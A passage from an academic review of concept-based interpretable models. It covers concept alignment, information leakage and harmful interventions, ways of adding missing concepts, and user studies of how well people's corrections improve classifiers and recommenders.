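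A year later, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combined the two sources. An expert labels a few pictures, and a statistical model extends those labels to pictures that the vision-language model represents similarly. The concepts were more accurate than those from a vision-language model alone, even when the expert labelled only 1% of the data, or 50 pictures in a collection of 5,000.

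Human annotation is an imperfect standard, though. According to Skirzyński and colleagues, eight of the ten datasets most used for concept models include subjective concepts. A model can match the annotators' labels for these concepts and still disagree with the person using it.

### When a name carries over

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, set out what has to be true for a person and a model to share a name. They imagine a user with a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts. She turns a knob, the picture changes, and she watches the model's values. If she can work out which value belongs to which knob, she can give both the same name. She can do so if each named value in the model satisfies

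Mⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ)

Mⱼ is the model's value number j. H is the list of the user's concepts, and π(j) picks out the one that corresponds to value j. μⱼ is the rule that turns this concept into the model's value, and Nⱼ is random noise that has nothing to do with her other concepts. Marconato and colleagues call the model aligned with the user if two conditions hold:

- **Each value depends on one concept.** While the user holds that concept fixed, turning any other knob leaves the value unchanged.
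- **The value moves in one direction.** As the user turns the knob up, the value on average keeps rising or keeps falling.

The value for "blue wings" fails the first condition, because it drops from 0.95 to 0.75 when the user keeps the wings blue but changes the species from bunting to jay. It may well satisfy the second, since repainting a brown wing blue would presumably raise it. The second condition matters more for graded concepts such as "dark wings". If that value rose as the wings went from pale to medium and fell as they went from medium to dark, it would depend only on the wings, but a user who saw it fall could not tell whether they had become lighter or darker.

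Accurate label predictions don't guarantee alignment, because the second part of the model can undo any scrambling of the concepts. Suppose a correct model scores birds as 2 × wings + 4 × crest. Another model might have one value equal to wings + crest and another equal to wings − crest. If its second part computes 3 × the sum − the difference, it gives every bird the same score as the correct model does, although the user has no name for what either value represents. Two values could also have their names swapped. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose "Latin" concepts for one and zero are the wrong way round. Somebody can fix this by comparing the values with labelled examples and swapping the names back.

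Concept labels rule out gross errors of this kind, but they still allow a value of 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for the other. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned values do not leak. In an example they take from Havasi and colleagues, a model has to tell cats from dogs by the concepts "tail" and "fur". Cats and dogs have both, so aligned values would be useless for the task. If the model succeeds, the values must contain other information.

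A value can also be aligned with its concept on the training pictures but not on new ones. In one experiment, a network learned the shape and size of figures that always appeared in the centre of the picture. When the figures moved toward the edges, the values for shape and size began to reveal position.

Alignment makes it much easier to check what the names mean. If the values are aligned, changing each of the user's concepts once is enough to find its match in the model, so ten yes-or-no concepts need about ten examples. Without alignment, it can take an example of every combination of the ten concepts, which is 1,024 examples.

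The definition is stricter than most users need. Marconato and colleagues point out that people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently, and that an apple-sorting model's concept of red needs to match the user's, but its concept of blue does not. Alignment also depends on the person. A model aligned with a doctor may not be aligned with her patient, and the annotators may have understood the concepts differently from both.

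The user with the jay has answered the question on the screen, but the second part of the model uses her answer as if it were the answer to a different question. Checking the wing more carefully would not help. If a memory like CB2M's stored her correction, the labels of similar jays would become wrong too. If she instead deleted "blue wings" for the sensible reason that both species have them, she would remove the only information that distinguished the two.

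### Can a user live with leakage?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is often necessary, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. The important thing is that corrections still improve the predictions, and the paper argues that they can if the model keeps the extra information separate from the values that users change.

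In the bird example, the model could have a second, unnamed value that is 1 for buntings and 0 for jays. To make the model use it, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss the model's error on the label when every named concept is set to its true value. "Blue wings" is then 1 for both species, so the second part can only tell them apart by the unnamed value. It might learn to compute 4 × the unnamed value − 2 and ignore the wings. The user can then confirm that the jay's wings are blue without changing the label.

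The paper calls leakage benign when the unnamed values contain whatever the picture reveals about the label beyond the true concepts (sufficiency), and each concept's own value contains what that concept adds (localization). Espinosa Zarlenga tested the extra loss term on the CUB birds, using only 22 concepts and simulated corrections. A CBM with 500 unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without them. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent CBM, and its accuracy rose with corrections.

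It also used the concepts in much the same way. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted concepts matched those of the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and without the extra loss term the overlap was 2.0.

This answer works well for someone who wants to correct misread concepts, but it is less help in removing a confounder, because the 500 unnamed values could easily encode snow. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern as legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. The paper also argues that, when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage would be less accurate and would explain its predictions no more completely. That is true, but a user can at least find and delete every reason that a model without leakage uses.

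Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, also dispute the claim about corrections. They prove that a true correction can do any amount of harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding. A correction changes the named value but not the unnamed ones, and the second part of the model may have learned to rely on combinations of the two, including those in which the named value is wrong. For example, it might have learned that "wings not blue" together with a certain unnamed value means a jay in shadow. Correcting the wings produces a combination it has never seen, so it could predict any label.

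Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term trains the model for the case where every concept is correct, but few users will check 50 concepts. Verghese and colleagues therefore tested the effect of correcting only some of them. They trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, and a program corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the loss term, the average error was lower after all 50 corrections than at the start, but in 91% of the orders it rose above its starting level at some point before then. Corrections tended to do more harm when the list left more of the task unexplained.

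Their remedy is another loss term, which penalises the model during training whenever one more true correction increases the error:

penalty = average of max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51% and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy on the birds stayed at about 78%. The increases were small even before the remedy, and the 91% counts even tiny ones, so most users would probably not notice the harm. But the average covers thousands of photographs, and on individual ones a true correction can turn the right label into a wrong one, as it did for the jay.

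## What can be done when the user's concept is missing from the model?

A user who corrects "blue wings" has a value with that name to correct, even if it also carries other information. But in many models, no concept value, prototype or other unit matches the concept she has in mind. Her concept may be absent, as "chairman" was for the people sorting Enron's email. It may share a unit with another concept, so that correcting one concept also changes the other. Or it may be spread over several units, so that correcting one unit leaves the rest unchanged.

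Merged and split concepts should be easier to repair than absent ones, because the information is already in the model and only has to be rearranged. An absent concept is especially hard to add if the model has discarded the details needed to recognize it.

### Leaving slots empty

*Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with space reserved for concepts that nobody has named yet. This interactive concept swapping network has a set of slots for each category, such as colour or shape, and each slot can hold one concept from that category, such as blue or triangle. The researchers used computer-drawn pictures of single objects in four shapes, four colours and two sizes, and gave the network six slots for each category, more than these pictures required.

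An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a smaller encoder for each category extracts the part that concerns colour, shape or size. The network scores how similar this extract is to each slot in the category, then sharpens the scores:

share of slot k = exp(sₖ / τ) / Σ exp(s / τ)

Here s is a similarity score, the sum runs over the category's slots, and τ controls how evenly the shares are divided among them. For two slots with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, a τ of 2 gives shares of 0.52 and 0.48, while a τ of 0.01 gives the first slot practically everything. The researchers lowered τ in steps from 2 to 0.00001, so that each picture ended up with roughly one slot per category. A decoder then redraws the picture from these shares alone, and training minimises the difference between the redrawn picture and the original.

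So far, nothing stops a colour slot from recording shape as well. To prevent this, the network trains on pairs of pictures labelled with the categories that match, but not with the matching colour or shape itself. For example, a small blue triangle and a large blue square are labelled as having the same colour. The program swaps their colour information before the decoder redraws them, so the decoder has to draw the triangle using the square's colour information. If that information also described a square, the drawing would come out wrong, so training removes from it whatever the two pictures do not have in common. Two different shades of blue end up in the same slot for the same reason.

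A user can find out what a slot holds by having the decoder draw a typical example or by looking at new pictures that share the slot. In two of the five training runs, she would have found circles and pentagons in the same slot. To separate them, a simulated user used the true labels to select every pentagon in the training set, and a penalty trained the network to assign those pictures to an empty shape slot. For concepts that had spread over several slots, the researchers inspected one picture of each of the 32 combinations of colour, shape and size, noted which slots each concept mainly used, and penalised the network for using the others.

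After these corrections, simple classifiers that saw only the slot shares identified the combination correctly in 100% of held-out pictures, compared with 99.9% before. If circles and pentagons had been indistinguishable, accuracy in those two runs could not have been much above 75%, so the classifiers must have distinguished them using traces elsewhere in the shares. The corrections therefore added almost no information, but they put it where a user could refer to it, as she must to write a rule about pentagons. The swapping mattered much more to accuracy. When the researchers averaged the paired extracts instead, the classifiers scored only 69%.

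The network can also learn a shape it has never encountered. To teach it half-circles, the simulated user chose an empty shape slot, and a penalty tied the half-circle pictures to that slot. A second penalty kept earlier pictures in their existing slots, since networks tend to lose old concepts while learning new ones.

White spots, which the researchers added to about half the objects, needed more preparation. Spots are a new category, so they could not go in an empty shape or colour slot. In the first round of training, the researchers had included an extra encoder without slots, which could record anything that colour, shape and size left out. In the second round, they replaced it with an encoder with slots and trained the new encoder on pairs showing whether two objects matched on spots. They froze the rest of the network to preserve the colours and shapes it had already learned. They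 report that the network learned both additions easily.

These conditions are favourable, since every picture contained one flat object in the centre, but someone still had to know which categories matched in each of 5,000 pairs. If the developer has not planned for leftover information, the network may already have discarded the spots. Stammer and colleagues also assume that the user's feedback is valid, and warn that a network trained to redraw pictures may miss fine-grained concepts. A detail that covers only a few pixels adds little to the error in the redrawn picture, even if it matters a great deal to an expert.

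### Asking which inputs belong to the concept

When the inputs already have names, a user can build the missing concept out of them. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, consider medical records, which list every diagnosis, prescription and procedure under its own code. A clinician thinks "this patient has anxiety", but in the record that concept is split over many codes, such as those for generalized anxiety and the drug lorazepam, and she may not be able to recall them all.

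In their model, a concept is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if at least one code on the list appears in the record. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the concepts. The user starts each list with a single code, and the program proposes others one at a time:

1. For every code it has not yet asked about, the program calculates how accurate the model would be with that code on the list, and keeps the top 5%.
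2. From these, it picks the code that the user seems most likely to accept, given her earlier answers about codes that tend to occur in the same patients.
3. The user accepts or rejects the code. If she accepts it, the program adds it to the list and refits the logistic regression.

The two filters prevent different mistakes. Using accuracy alone, a program might propose "other insomnia" for the anxiety list, because insomnia is related to psychiatric outcomes in a similar way, and would keep making similar proposals after the user refused. If it used only the user's likely answers, it would keep finding codes closely related to the first and miss unrelated codes for the same condition.

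The researchers tested this on 9,802 patients, predicting who would receive an antipsychotic drug within a year of their first antidepressant, and on 7,496 restaurants, predicting good or bad ratings from the words in reviews. The concepts included anxiety and addiction for the patients, and service and ambiance for the restaurants. The researchers also deleted the patients' recorded gender, so the program had to rebuild "female" from other codes. The table compares their method with two other ways of teaching the same concepts and with a random forest, which predicts without concepts.

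| Method | Patients: concepts right | Patients: label right | Restaurants: concepts right | Restaurants: label right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting or rejecting inputs | 77.8% | 60.6% | 70.7% | 78.0% |
| Labelling whole cases | 59.8% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 75.3% |
| Guiding a topic model | 64.8% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 81.1% |
| Random forest | – | 67.0% | – | 93.5% |

With ten proposals per concept, the method recovered the concepts clearly better than the other methods did. It predicted the patients' labels about as well as the topic model, though every concept-based method was much less accurate than the random forest. Questions about codes are also easier for the user than questions about cases, because a clinician can judge a code on sight but has to read the chart to say whether a patient has anxiety.

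However, a program gave all the answers. It accepted any input on a list that the first author had written, partly with advice from a psychiatrist. This suits a method that learns lists, but real concepts may not be lists. For example, doctors prescribe lorazepam for seizures as well as anxiety, but one prescription is enough for the model to classify a patient as having anxiety. A clinician who accepts the code cannot add "unless the patient has epilepsy". The participant in the email study who wanted "resume" to count only in job applications had the same difficulty.

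The program proposes only inputs that improve its predictions, so it builds only part of the user's concept. In the restaurant data, adding words at random from the full lists never matched the method's accuracy, which suggests that some words belong to a concept but make the predictions worse. The approach also does not work for photographs, because nobody can say whether an individual input, such as the 4,000th pixel, belongs to "wing".

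### Writing the concept in words

People can supply a missing concept in words, because they can describe a feature of a photograph without listing its pixels. In *ALICE*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) asked an amateur birdwatcher how to tell pairs of similar species apart. They used 25 species from the CUB collection, with only 15 training photographs of each. In each round, the program selected the species whose photographs the network encoded most similarly, and the birdwatcher checked a field guide before describing how they differed. For two gulls, the birdwatcher answered that the ring-billed gull has a black ring near the tip of its bill, while the California gull has a red spot near the tip of its lower mandible.

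A simple parser then reduced this sentence to the word "bill", dropping the black ring and the red spot that distinguish the birds. Using locations that came with the dataset, the program made a crop of the bill from every training photograph of the two gulls. It then trained a small classifier for just this pair on both the crops and the whole photographs. The classifier had to learn the ring and the spot on its own from the crops and their labels.

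Even so, 12 explanations raised accuracy from 59.5% to 76.1%, about as much as doubling the number of photographs. About seven points of this gain came from giving similar species their own classifiers, which needed no crops, and about nine came from adding the crops. Crops of randomly chosen body parts gave only 64.4%, so the birdwatcher's choice of part mattered, unlike the human attention maps in the experiments on HINT.

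ALICE therefore accepted free-form language but could use only the names of body parts. Its parser skips words it has no rule for, so a request to ignore the wings might have produced crops of the wings.

Vision-language models encode pictures and text in the same space, so any phrase can serve as a concept, with its similarity to the picture as its value. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) describes OpenCBM, which lets users change the list of phrases without retraining the model. It aligns an image network with the vision-language model's encodings, then reconstructs the classifier's last layer from the phrases on the list. A new phrase can't supply a feature that the encodings lack, though. It is also easy to add phrases that no photograph could confirm. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, point out that OpenCBM's additions for birds include facts about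 diet and related species.

The concept words may also matter less than they appear to. *V2C-CBM* (2025) tested a model that classified photographs of food using concepts from the 10,000 most common English words, then removed every word that could describe food. With one training photograph per category, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 29.7%, but with all the training data it fell only from 92.8% to 86.3%. Given enough examples, the classifier could recognise most dishes from their similarity to words unrelated to food. Deleting a single word such as "cheese" would therefore probably change very little.

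### Corrections in conversation

The large language model in *Chat-CBM* takes the names of the concepts detected in a picture, along with some worked examples and sometimes a description of each candidate category, and picks a category. In one example, it misclassified a crested auklet as a rhinoceros auklet, partly because the concept predictor had reported black eyes and a black bill. The user could correct this by saying that the eyes are white and the bill orange-red, or could mention a forward-arching feather on the head, which was not on the concept list. Either statement changed the answer to crested auklet.

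A third message also worked, although it contained no information about the bird. It told the language model to compare the whole set of concepts with the examples and not to rely on just one or two. Users can also tell the language model to ignore certain concepts, such as those about size. Both instructions correct the reasoning, which in an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) can be done only by changing the weights.

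However, such a message only changes how the language model uses the list. As with other interventions, the image part stays the same. The language model also can't look at the photograph to check the feather. It chooses from a shortlist drawn up by the original classifier, so a better description of the bird will not help if the right species is not on the shortlist.

The Caption Bottleneck Model of Cagliyan and colleagues has no concept list. A vision-language model writes several captions for each picture, usually five, and a program deletes any names of categories or broader groups. A text classifier then predicts the category from each caption, and the program averages the results. To find out which phrases matter, the program deletes them one at a time and measures how far the score for the correct category drops. It groups similar phrases into concepts and ranks them by importance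 for each category. On the CUB bird dataset, the model identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a recent CBM that uses image features.

The user can correct this model by adding a phrase to the caption. On the 20 categories that the model most often got wrong in each of three datasets, adding one phrase raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% for small pictures of everyday things, and from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds.

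Although the researchers call this human intervention, a program chose each phrase. It looked up the picture's true category and added that category's top-ranked concept, whether or not the feature was visible. The phrase was therefore one that strongly raises the score for the right answer. The results show that the classifier responds to added text, which is necessary for this kind of correction. But a user who does not know the answer would have to choose a phrase by looking at the picture. Adding top-ranked phrases from the wrong categories would be a useful further test. If those lowered accuracy as much as the original phrases raised it, the classifier would be as easy to mislead as to correct.

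The classifier has access only to text, so the user can read everything it uses. The researchers also describe the model as free of leakage for this reason, which seems too strong. If the captioning model tended to write "slender" for one species and "slim" for another, the classifier could learn to use the difference, although no reader would consider it a reason for the classification.

### Does the wording change what a model relies on?

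In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested whether vision-language models follow an instruction similar to "go by the shape, not the colour". Their pictures had conflicting shapes and textures, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. A model that answers "cat" has used the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has used the texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers.

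People have a shape bias of 96%, compared with 22% for a standard image network. Most of the vision-language models scored between about 53% and 74% when asked a neutral question. The researchers then tried instructions, such as one to identify the primary shape in the image, and had a language model write and improve others. Instructions could lower the shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% without much effect on accuracy.

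The wording of an instruction changes what a model relies on, but only within limits. Even with the most effective instructions, models relied on shape far less than humans do, and they were often easier to steer toward texture than toward shape. The researchers found that the image encoder passes on both cues and that the language part tends to suppress one of them. So an instruction can influence which of the encoder's recorded cues the model uses, but it cannot add a missing one. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely.

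An instruction applies to every picture it accompanies, which is an advantage over a mark or a corrected value. But it doesn't change the model, so its effect ends when somebody removes it from the prompt. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes using free-text explanations in two loops. One uses the explanation to improve the system's immediate response, and the other adds validated explanations to the training data.

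People do not always prefer free language, either. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared three ways for people to build their own filters for online content: labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts for a language model. Participants preferred labelling to prompting when they had intuitive preferences that they could not define well, and writing rules gave them a stronger sense of control than prompting did. A user may recognise what she objects to before she can describe it, and a text prompt is of little use to her until she can.

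### Whose vocabulary should give way?

These remedies all change the model to suit the user. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will also need new words, because people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit in a neural network whose activity correlated with whether reviews were positive or negative. That name can lead people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment, and a new name would remind them that it probably doesn't. The same could be said of the "blue wings" value that was lower for jays than for buntings.

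Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, but think the descriptions would be too long to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat". A good new word also has to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to use often, which resembles what Rosch and colleagues found about everyday categories.

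The researchers also show how to teach a language model a new word. They add the word to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of answers where one shows the intended meaning and the other does not. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, the word has no effect unless somebody uses it. One such word stands for variety. When the researchers asked the language model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so a randomly chosen number had only about a 20% chance of appearing even once in 100 guesses. Adding the new word to the request made the guesses much more varied.

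Another word works in the opposite direction, conveying the model's concept to people. The researchers trained it on the answers that Gemma had scored highest and lowest, so that it stood for Gemma's own standard of "good". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. From this, a person can learn that Gemma gives refusals low scores. However, "extremely good" answers scored only modestly higher than "extremely not good" ones, at 3.8 versus 3.2 out of 5.

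In a more thorough follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers taught a small version of Gemma words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The method could let users add a concept that they can illustrate but not describe. However, each word took 2,100 training examples written by another language model. The concepts also concerned the style and content of text, so applying the method to a classifier's reasons would be an extrapolation.

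In the same study, researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model. No English speaker would expect "lack" to mean "brief". Familiar words can therefore affect a model in unexpected ways, and a user who writes a correction in plain English cannot be sure that the model will apply it as she intended.

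The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play better than any person. They used example positions to teach these concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, and all four became better at solving such positions. But Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that a new word works only if its meaning is just beyond what the learner already understands, and most of AlphaZero's ideas would be well beyond that for most people.

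In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) start from the opposite position, arguing that communication between people and AI systems should serve the people, and so should use symbols they already understand. A system can use any internal representations, as long as it can translate between them and the shared symbols. Abstractions that a machine develops to work efficiently will not necessarily make sense to anyone else. In complex tasks, exchanging raw material instead, such as highlighted regions or recordings of behaviour, would be far too much work for people.

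They expect any initial list of symbols to be incomplete, and want the system to detect when it is. In one of their projects, a user asks why a planning system chose its plan over the one she expected. The program tries to answer using concepts she has supplied, each with positive and negative examples. If it can't, it can infer that a concept is missing. It might then highlight the relevant part of the situation and ask her to name what matters there, which would be a better use of a saliency map than asking her to correct it.

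A missing concept is harder to notice when the program is interpreting a correction than when it is giving an explanation. Suppose that a user marks the snow behind a husky, and the program's list of concepts contains "white" but not "snow". Because "white" fits the mark well, the program may interpret it as an objection to white and never ask the user what she meant. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system should always remain somewhat uncertain about the user's meaning.

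The two positions overlap. Hewitt and colleagues also want words for human concepts that a machine lacks, and Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a system with superhuman abilities may have to teach people new concepts, as tutoring software does. They disagree about who should adapt when there is a choice. For most of the confounders in this literature, the case for adapting the model is stronger. Snow, timestamps and hospital tags already have ordinary names, and the user has the authority to reject them as reasons. She needs a new word only when the model relies on something people have never had to name, such as the traces of image compression that misled the prototype networks.

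It also matters how long the new word would stay useful. A grandmaster can keep using a chess idea learned from AlphaZero without the model, but a user who learns what one unit of a classifier stands for may have to learn the units' meanings again after the next retraining. In five training runs of the concept swapping network on the same pictures, circles and pentagons shared a slot in two runs and had separate slots in the other three.

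## Do corrections from real people improve the result?

A simulated user never has to learn what a concept or a slot stands for, because it looks up the right correction in the dataset. Teso and Kersting assumed that their simulated user's corrections were correct and complete, and noted that real users' corrections may be neither, especially those from non-experts. Real people make mistakes, get tired and disagree with each other. Many also leave a faulty explanation alone even when they could correct it.

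### How good are people's corrections?

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of corrections from 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, without a classifier. Participants had six seconds to confirm each box or drag it to the right place. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs each, and 60% of the boxes were in the right place.

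The participants' final boxes covered 76% of the face on average, but only 62% on the photographs that were hardest to make out. They covered 80% when the original box was right and 69% when it was wrong, so people did worse on the photographs that needed correcting. The wrong boxes do not seem to have misled them much. Half of those boxes covered a quarter of the face and the other half missed it completely, so perfect corrections would have overlapped them by 12.5% on average, compared with the actual overlap of 18%.

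The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the order of a model's mistakes affects the person correcting it. They cite one study in which seeing a model's correct answers first led people to rely on it too much, while seeing its errors first led them to underestimate it. In another, letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it. In the new experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed at 60% for the rest. This made almost no difference to the quality of their corrections or to how accurate and trustworthy they thought the model was. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs with wrong boxes, where the corrections of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped with the wrong boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. In the second experiment, which had a pretend update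 between two sessions, the quality of the first session had no effect on how much people agreed with the model in the second.

This is good news for XIL, because a model makes many of its mistakes early, when it is barely trained. But finding a face takes no expertise, and a session of 40 photographs lasted four minutes at most, so the experiment could not test what happens when people get tired. It also used no real model, so it could not test whether boxes that cover 69% of a face are good enough to train on. For some methods, they may not be. When Friedrich and colleagues had a program mark only half of each confounder, training with altered copies lost most of its benefit.

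People also disagree about what to correct, and how much they disagree seems to depend on the form of the explanation. In the trial of CBDebug, which retrains a model after people reject concepts, two people reviewed each trained model. Enouen and Galhotra report that when the concepts were groups of image patches, the reviewers' average agreement was 97.9% on the bird data and 82.4% on the photographs of cats and dogs. When the concepts were words, the averages were 51.4% and 44.8%. A patch of bamboo is plainly not part of a bird, whereas "green primary color", a concept in one of the models, could refer to a bird's feathers or to the leaves behind it.

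### Melanoma and blackjack

Furby and colleagues ran two trials in which people made decisions with advice from a concept bottleneck model (CBM). In one, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs of skin as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed its diagnosis and its values for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could change any value with a slider, and the diagnosis updated immediately. Half the participants also saw saliency maps.

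Seven of the 12 people used the sliders. They made 93 interventions on 32 of the 120 photographs judged, and only 14 interventions changed the model's diagnosis. About half of the 93 (48) look like attempts to correct an error, which the researchers define as moving a concept once, to a value near 0 or 1. The other 45 were smaller or repeated movements, which suggests that people were testing how the model would respond.

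The people who intervened got 78.6% of the diagnoses right, and those who did not got 78.0%. With so few participants, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about ten percentage points. Participants with saliency maps scored 81.7% and those without scored 75.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The model alone correctly diagnosed 70% of these photographs. Nobody made the diagnoses without the model, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

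Furby and colleagues measure trust by how often participants agreed with the model. Participants agreed with its first diagnosis on 82% of the photographs where they left the sliders alone and on 66% of those where they used them. The researchers conclude that people who did not intervene trusted the model too much, and that interventions brought trust closer to the model's real accuracy. It seems just as likely that people used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. The researchers also report that agreement rose to 78% after interventions, but this figure counts a match with any diagnosis the model gave along the way. Agreement with its final diagnosis was 66%, the same as with its first.

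In the other trial, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each. They played the first game alone and the rest with a model that looked at the cards and recommended a move. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. A move counted as right if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score. Half the players had a model that recommended the right move 98.9% of the time in tests. The others had a model that was right 81.3% of the time, because the researchers had trained it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design.

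The table gives the share of right moves. In the first game, without a model, it was 74.4%.

| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

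Showing players the concepts improved their moves, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.042 in a one-tailed test). Letting players change the concepts brought no further significant improvement. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, but they chose to use them and may already have been more careful or better at blackjack.

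With the accurate model, the best policy was to take its advice, but no group came close to doing so. Its concept values were right 99.8% of the time, so moving a slider usually made a value wrong, and a player who then followed the altered advice was relying on a recommendation she had made worse. This may be why interventions could increase agreement without improving the moves. The increase was also small. On the 60 or so moves where players used the sliders, agreement rose from 77% with the model's first recommendation to 83% with its last, a difference of about four moves.

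In the skin trial and with the inaccurate blackjack model, interventions mostly made the concept values more accurate. The blackjack model's advice improved as well, but the skin model's diagnoses did not. Furby and colleagues suspect that people were correcting concepts that had little effect on the model's answer. That would fit the bird study by Barker and colleagues, in which people chose concepts that were less useful than randomly selected ones.

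Use of the sliders declined as both trials went on, perhaps because people had learned how the model worked or because the novelty had worn off. But the blackjack players kept making about two interventions per move when the model had misread a concept, so they were still noticing its errors. A questionnaire about the quality of the explanations was less informative, because players who had the accurate model and saw no explanations gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, close to the highest of any group, 0.78.

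### Telling a classifier where to look

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested a way for users to correct a bird classifier by choosing image regions. The classifier divides a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid and compares the patches with those of the 50 most similar training photographs. Users could choose which patches it compared and see the new prediction. In one example, the classifier used only the bird's body and misclassified a cardinal as a summer tanager. When the user added the beak, it classified the bird correctly.

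Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise decided 1,400 times whether to accept or reject the classifier's original prediction, which was wrong half the time. They were right 72.68% of the time with a fixed explanation and 73.57% when they could choose the patches, but the difference was not statistically significant. Furby and colleagues swap these two figures when they cite them. With either kind of explanation, people accepted about 86% of the correct predictions but rejected only about 60% of the wrong ones.

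People seem to have treated a prediction as reliable if it stayed the same whichever patches they chose. They accepted such predictions 91% of the time when the classifier was right, but rejected them only 53% of the time when it was wrong, hardly better than guessing. Even when their choice of patches led the classifier to the right species, so that the correct answer was on the screen, they rejected the original, wrong prediction only 65% of the time.

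Nguyen and colleagues point out that the birds were mostly large and central, so the classifier usually relied on the right part of the image already. The participants also knew about machine learning but not necessarily about birds, and a user who can't tell a cardinal from a tanager has little to contribute by choosing patches.

### Editing a list of interests

The most encouraging result that Furby and colleagues cite comes from Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023), who describe a recommender called LACE in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*. LACE summarises the papers a person has read as a short list of concepts, such as "passage retrieval", and uses the list to recommend others. Each concept has a value computed from the person's own papers:

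Vᵢ = Σⱼ Qⱼᵢ Sⱼ / Σⱼ Qⱼᵢ

Sⱼ is the encoding of sentence j, and Qⱼᵢ is how much of that sentence the program assigns to concept i. If the program assigns all of one sentence and half of another to "passage retrieval", the concept's value is two thirds of the first encoding plus one third of the second. When a user deselects a concept, its value no longer affects the ranking. She can also type in a new concept, and the program then reassigns the sentences and computes the new concept's value.

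Twenty computer science researchers tried LACE in hour-long sessions. They first edited the list, each deleting about five concepts and adding about one. They then looked at 30 recommendations, saved the papers that interested them, and adjusted the list to get better ones. Recommendation quality was scored by NDCG, which is highest when the papers a user wants are at the top. The score rose from 50.9 to 74.8 out of 100 for the first five papers, and from 71.7 to 86.2 for the first 20.

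These are gains over the user's own starting point. The same people also used a recommender without concepts, which only let them exclude some of its starting papers. Its scores rose by 40% and 19%, and the difference in gains between the two systems was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting people adjust the recommendations, and the trial doesn't establish that concepts were a better way to do so. The starting scores were also taken after users had tidied the list, so the gains measure how well users could steer the recommender, not the benefit of correcting its mistakes.

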